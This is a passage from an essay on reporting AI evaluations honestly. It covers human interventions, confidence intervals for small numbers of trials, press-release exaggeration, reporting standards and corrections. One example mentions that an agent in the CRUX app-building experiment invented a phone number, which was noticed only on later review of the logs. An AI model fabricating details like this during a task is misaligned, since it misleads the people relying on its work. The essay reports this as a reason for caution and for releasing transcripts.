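A report should list every instance of human help, because people will disagree about what counts. Apple's rules and security checks accounted for three of the other four interventions, and the fourth was a restart after OpenClaw crashed. Kapoor and colleagues blamed the crash on infrastructure and acknowledged that this was a judgement call. But if an agent is a model plus its scaffold, the crash was also the agent's failure, and the agent needed avoidable help twice. Readers can count for themselves because the researchers described all five interventions.

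A report should claim only what the experiment supports, and it should name the nearest conclusions that don't follow, as METR did for its trial of programmers. Apple's reviewers raised no objections to the breathing app, so the experiment can't show how the agent would handle a rejection. Their approval is also weak evidence of quality, since they let the broken switch through.

Finally, evaluators should release the transcripts. The CRUX team noticed the invented phone number only when they later reviewed the logs, which they then published so others could look for anything they had missed. Outsiders can use the logs to check the account of this run, but they can't repeat it exactly, because Apple's reviewers and the web will have changed. Some transcripts are too dangerous to publish. For tests involving chemical or biological weapons, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues,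 2025) recommends showing the sensitive details to an independent body and publishing that body's statement.

### How much a few attempts can show

If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A standard 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so after *n* failures its upper limit is

highest plausible success rate = 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

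If a model fails all 25 attempts, as in Apple's tests of the larger puzzles, the upper limit of a two-sided 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 14%. A one-sided interval, which puts the whole 5% at one end, lowers that limit to 11%, so researchers should state which kind they used.

| Attempts | If all fail, the true success rate could be as high as | If all succeed, it could be as low as |
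|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 25 | 14% | 86% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 96.4% |

The CRUX agent succeeded in its only full attempt, which is compatible with a success rate of one in 40. No company would rely on an agent that succeeded so rarely, but a spammer might, because 40 submissions at $25 each would cost only $1,000, though they would also involve waiting. Kapoor and colleagues were worried enough about spam to warn Apple four weeks before they published.

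These intervals cover only chance variation, not the effects of a small token budget or an unclear instruction. Also, 25 attempts at one puzzle reveal little about performance on other puzzles.

An average score can also hide how dependable an agent is. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. Suppose both score 70%. One always solves the same seven tasks out of ten, so a company can rely on it for those seven. The other has a 70% chance on every task, so its chance of solving a given task five times in a row is only 17%. Evaluators can show the difference by running each task several times and publishing the results for each task.

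### Does careful wording reach the news?

The best evidence comes from health research. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the original papers and 668 news stories. The researchers counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the paper, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause. Between 33% and 40% of the press releases exaggerated, depending on the type of claim. When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not.

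*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015. It found the same pattern for causal claims and for animal results applied to people, but not for health advice. Neither study proves that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since the same topic may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate.

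In a randomised trial, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019, *Claims of causality in health news*) worked with nine press offices on 312 press releases. For a randomly chosen group, they suggested changes to make the headline and main claims match the strength of the evidence. In that group, 56% of news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% in the rest. In both groups, 55% of the press releases got news coverage.

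The effect was small partly because the press releases barely differed. Many press officers had already written cautiously, and they could reject the suggestions. In the final press releases about observational studies, 76% of headlines were suitably cautious with the suggestions and 70% without. The equal news coverage is therefore weak evidence that cautious wording doesn't reduce coverage. Adams and colleagues also compared press releases by their actual wording, regardless of which group they had been randomly assigned to. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the press release's headline did, and 32% when it did not. That gap is much larger, but it could have causes other than the press release's wording.

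They also looked at separate caveats, such as a sentence saying that the study could not establish a cause. Only 20% of news stories included such a caveat when the press release had one, and under 1% did when it had none. An evaluator should therefore put limits such as "one run" and "a simple app" into the main claim, where they are harder to drop than in a separate caveat.

### Do bolder claims win anyway?

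Many evaluators will worry that careful wording gets less attention than bolder claims, and they may be partly right, since exaggeration seems likely to bring a modest increase in coverage. The two British studies found no significant advantage for exaggeration, but in all six of their comparisons (three per study), the exaggerated press releases got more coverage, by 1 to 12 percentage points. Bratton and colleagues also cite a Dutch study of 129 press releases, in which the exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage.

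The reward may be larger for AI, where a company's chief executive can post a claim directly to millions of people. News of Cursor's browser reached a huge audience that way, and research on university press offices provides little evidence about such posts.

A careful claim can still be interesting. The invented phone number is probably the most memorable detail of the CRUX experiment, and it is also one of the main reasons not to trust such an agent unsupervised. Attention also does little good if it leads people to the wrong decision. To judge how much spam to expect, Apple needed to know how much the waiting cost and how much of the human help a spammer would have to repeat.

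### Reporting standards

Several groups have turned this advice into checklists. The STREAM standard, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The criteria cover the exact model version, the number of runs, what evidence would overturn the conclusion, and any notable disagreement about what the results mean, among other things. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for papers that test an existing model on practical work. They want journals to enforce it and funders to make grants conditional on it.

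Governments have also begun to write guidance. NIST's draft voluntary practices from January 2026 include a section on analysing and reporting results, which covers qualified claims and the release of transcripts. In November, NIST asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where uplift means how much better people do a task with AI than without it.

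In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advised evaluators to define an ability before testing it, and to state what the definition leaves out. That limits what they can claim afterwards. But its guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, and most stretching happens at that stage.

Few published results come close to these standards. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 102,000 results from 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the records lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. This may overstate the problem, because the databases they used might omit settings that appear only in the text of a paper. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. When several organisations had reported the same measure,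 their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

Reuel and colleagues note that earlier documentation schemes, which evaluators had to fill in by hand, were never widely adopted. Their system fills in most of its cards automatically from existing records.

Publicity may help too. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of press releases about correlations that overstated them as causes fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after Sumner's widely publicised study. Chance or something else could also explain the fall.

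### Corrections

Researchers who post a paper online before peer review can usually add a revised version while the old one stays available. But people rarely say which version they are citing. A reference to Apple's 2025 puzzle study could mean the version with the impossible river-crossing puzzles or the one without them.

The first version of a result often remains the one people know, because the revision gets less news coverage. Suppose 100 articles discuss a study, 90 of them in the first two weeks, and a correction appears in week ten. Unless someone updates the early articles, at most ten can mention the correction, and a person who searches for the study will mostly find articles that don't.

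Researchers can make a correction harder to miss by putting a dated list of changes at the top of the new version. "We removed the puzzles with six or more pairs because they have no solution" is more useful than "minor revisions". If the main claim has changed, the title or the first line of the abstract should change too, since many people read no further. Researchers should also post the correction wherever they announced the original result, and send it to journalists who covered the study.

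The list should show whether each change affects a conclusion, because critics can stretch corrections too. None of the eight corrections to Guess and Coppock's article changed a conclusion, but without that information they sound damning.
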